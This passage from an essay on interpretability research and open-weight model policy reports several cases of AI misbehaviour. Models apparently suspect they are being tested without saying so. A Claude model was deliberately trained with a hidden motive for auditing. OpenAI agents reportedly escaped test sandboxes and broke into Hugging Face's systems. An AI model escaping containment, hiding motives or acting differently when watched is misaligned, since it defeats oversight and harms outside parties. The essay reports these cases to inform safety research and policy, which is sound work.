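Anthropic has also moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Its interpretability team says in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss a problem. Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

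The best-documented of these tools started inside the company. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it on three Claude models. It uses two extra copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short explanation of it.
2. The second copy receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.
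3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The tool therefore uses ordinary sentences where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of features. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because training doesn't directly require the sentences to be accurate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Anthropic used this interpretability tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the tool's explanations suggested that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. Anthropic also tried the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor with the tool identified the motive 12 to 15%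 of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The explanations also sometimes included invented details. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

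Anthropic then released the code and trained versions for several open models, along with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Outsiders can now test how often the explanations are true, which they could not do on Claude. But results on small models may understate what the method can do, because the explanations come from a copy of the model, and a stronger model may well write better ones.

Some methods have moved in both directions. Anthropic's Jacobian lens develops an idea similar to the logit lens, which was first used on GPT-2. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version that discards noisy measurements and includes an improvement posted on the public forum LessWrong. They released it with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Researchers also take methods with them. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the 2025 comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods,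 is a lead author of Anthropic's text tool.

### Three months behind, or a year

Findings about open models are more likely to apply to closed ones if the two are close in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index. A publicly available closed model had first reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

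The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, as probably happened with Qwen.

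For many researchers, the practical gap is even larger. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each its weights take up 1.1 terabytes, far more than a university group's graphics card can hold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Groups that study GPT-2 or Pythia are much further behind. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these measures includes.

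A small gap between open models and the frontier lets outsiders study new behaviour while it still matters. An open model three months behind the frontier may well hide a mistake during a day of work as an agent, which nobody can study in GPT-2. Researchers also need methods that work on such models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by DeepMind's interpretability team, says that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long chains of reasoning (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). It also announces the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

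The 2023 argument for releasing weights, however, depended on open models staying well behind closed ones. Companies with closed models still reach each new level of ability first, so open releases do not set the frontier. But a three-month gap leaves little time to prepare between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and an open one that anyone can run. As open models catch up, they become more useful to safety researchers, but this part of the argument for releasing them becomes weaker.

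### The dispute over net effect

Defenders of open weights argue that releasing them helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research. Safety researchers need to inspect and alter a finished model, and a release lets them do both. People who want to make models more capable mostly need computing power, data and training methods, and companies already pay them to do this work. Many of them can also build products on a closed model without seeing its weights.

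Capabilities research also benefits from open weights. In Georgetown's survey of work that required weights, most papers fine-tuned a model for a particular task. But safety research is a much smaller field, so the same release could speed it up by a larger percentage. Suppose, for example, that dangerous AI is ten years away and the safety work needed to control it will take twelve, so the safety work finishes two years late. If open releases speed up capabilities by 5% and safety by 20%, dangerous AI arrives in about 9.5 years and the safety work takes 10, so it is only half a year late. If they speed up capabilities by 25% and safety still by 20%, dangerous AI arrives in eight years and the safety work is again two years late.

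Nobody has good estimates of either percentage. The effect on capabilities depends partly on whether open developers make their own discoveries or copy others. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* discusses claims that some of them train on the outputs of closed models. If that is true, open releases mostly spread existing abilities instead of creating new ones. The essay also points out that many participants in the debate have something to gain. Closed companies, for example, want to protect their valuations, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model.

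Misuse doesn't fit into this calculation, because it can do harm long before any system escapes human control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, acknowledge that open weights allow more research and testing, but warn that users can modify the models however they like and run them without oversight, and that a released model can't be recalled. Studying how a model refuses harmful requests requires the same access as removing the refusals.

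There is now direct evidence of the danger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that its successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 open-weight model families for the risks specific to releasing weights. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

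Developers decide about one release at a time, though much of this debate treats open models as a single category. GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo are already available, so researchers who study basic mechanisms would lose little if nobody released another frontier-level model. Those who study capable agents would lose much more, but capable agents are also the most useful to criminals. The model families built for research are not the most capable ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the full data recipe that the official definition of open source requires. A developer could therefore do a lot for research by publishing the data and checkpoints of a modest model, with much less risk than releasing the weights of its strongest one. Casper and colleagues also argue for openness about methods and evaluations, not just weights.

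### Access without release

Companies could instead let selected outsiders study the internals of closed models. Researchers might work on a company's premises, or submit experiments that run on its computers and return only the results. This would let them examine the model that people use, so they wouldn't have to assume that a finding about Qwen carries over. The company could also keep the weights from spreading and stop dangerous experiments.

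Outside researchers had some access to the strongest systems in 2026, but often not to the internals. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restricted test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI. By Henry's account, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators learned a lot about what the agents had written and done, but they could not trace a circuit or fit a probe.

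Fellowships go further in some ways. Anthropic's fellows develop interpretability methods with its staff, as Ayonrinde did with the improved lens. But the company chooses the fellows and takes only a few.

Controlled access would also make a poor shared standard, even if companies offered much more of it. Geneticists who doubted Morgan's maps could order the flies and repeat the crosses. Someone who doubts a result on a closed model has to ask the company for permission, and may find that it has retired the model. Other groups can't build common tools for weights they don't have. A company may also restrict what researchers publish, and it has an interest in which researchers get access.

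Such conditions may keep newcomers out. After DuPont eased its terms for engineered mice, newcomers accounted for most of the extra citations. A company that admits only established safety groups may likewise miss the people most likely to try something new.

Controlled access is better suited to checking a particular model before or after its release. To support research that others can repeat, a company could keep a retired closed model running unchanged for many years and let any qualified group measure its activations. This would be more like a stock centre than visiting the company is, but outsiders would still depend on the company to maintain access.
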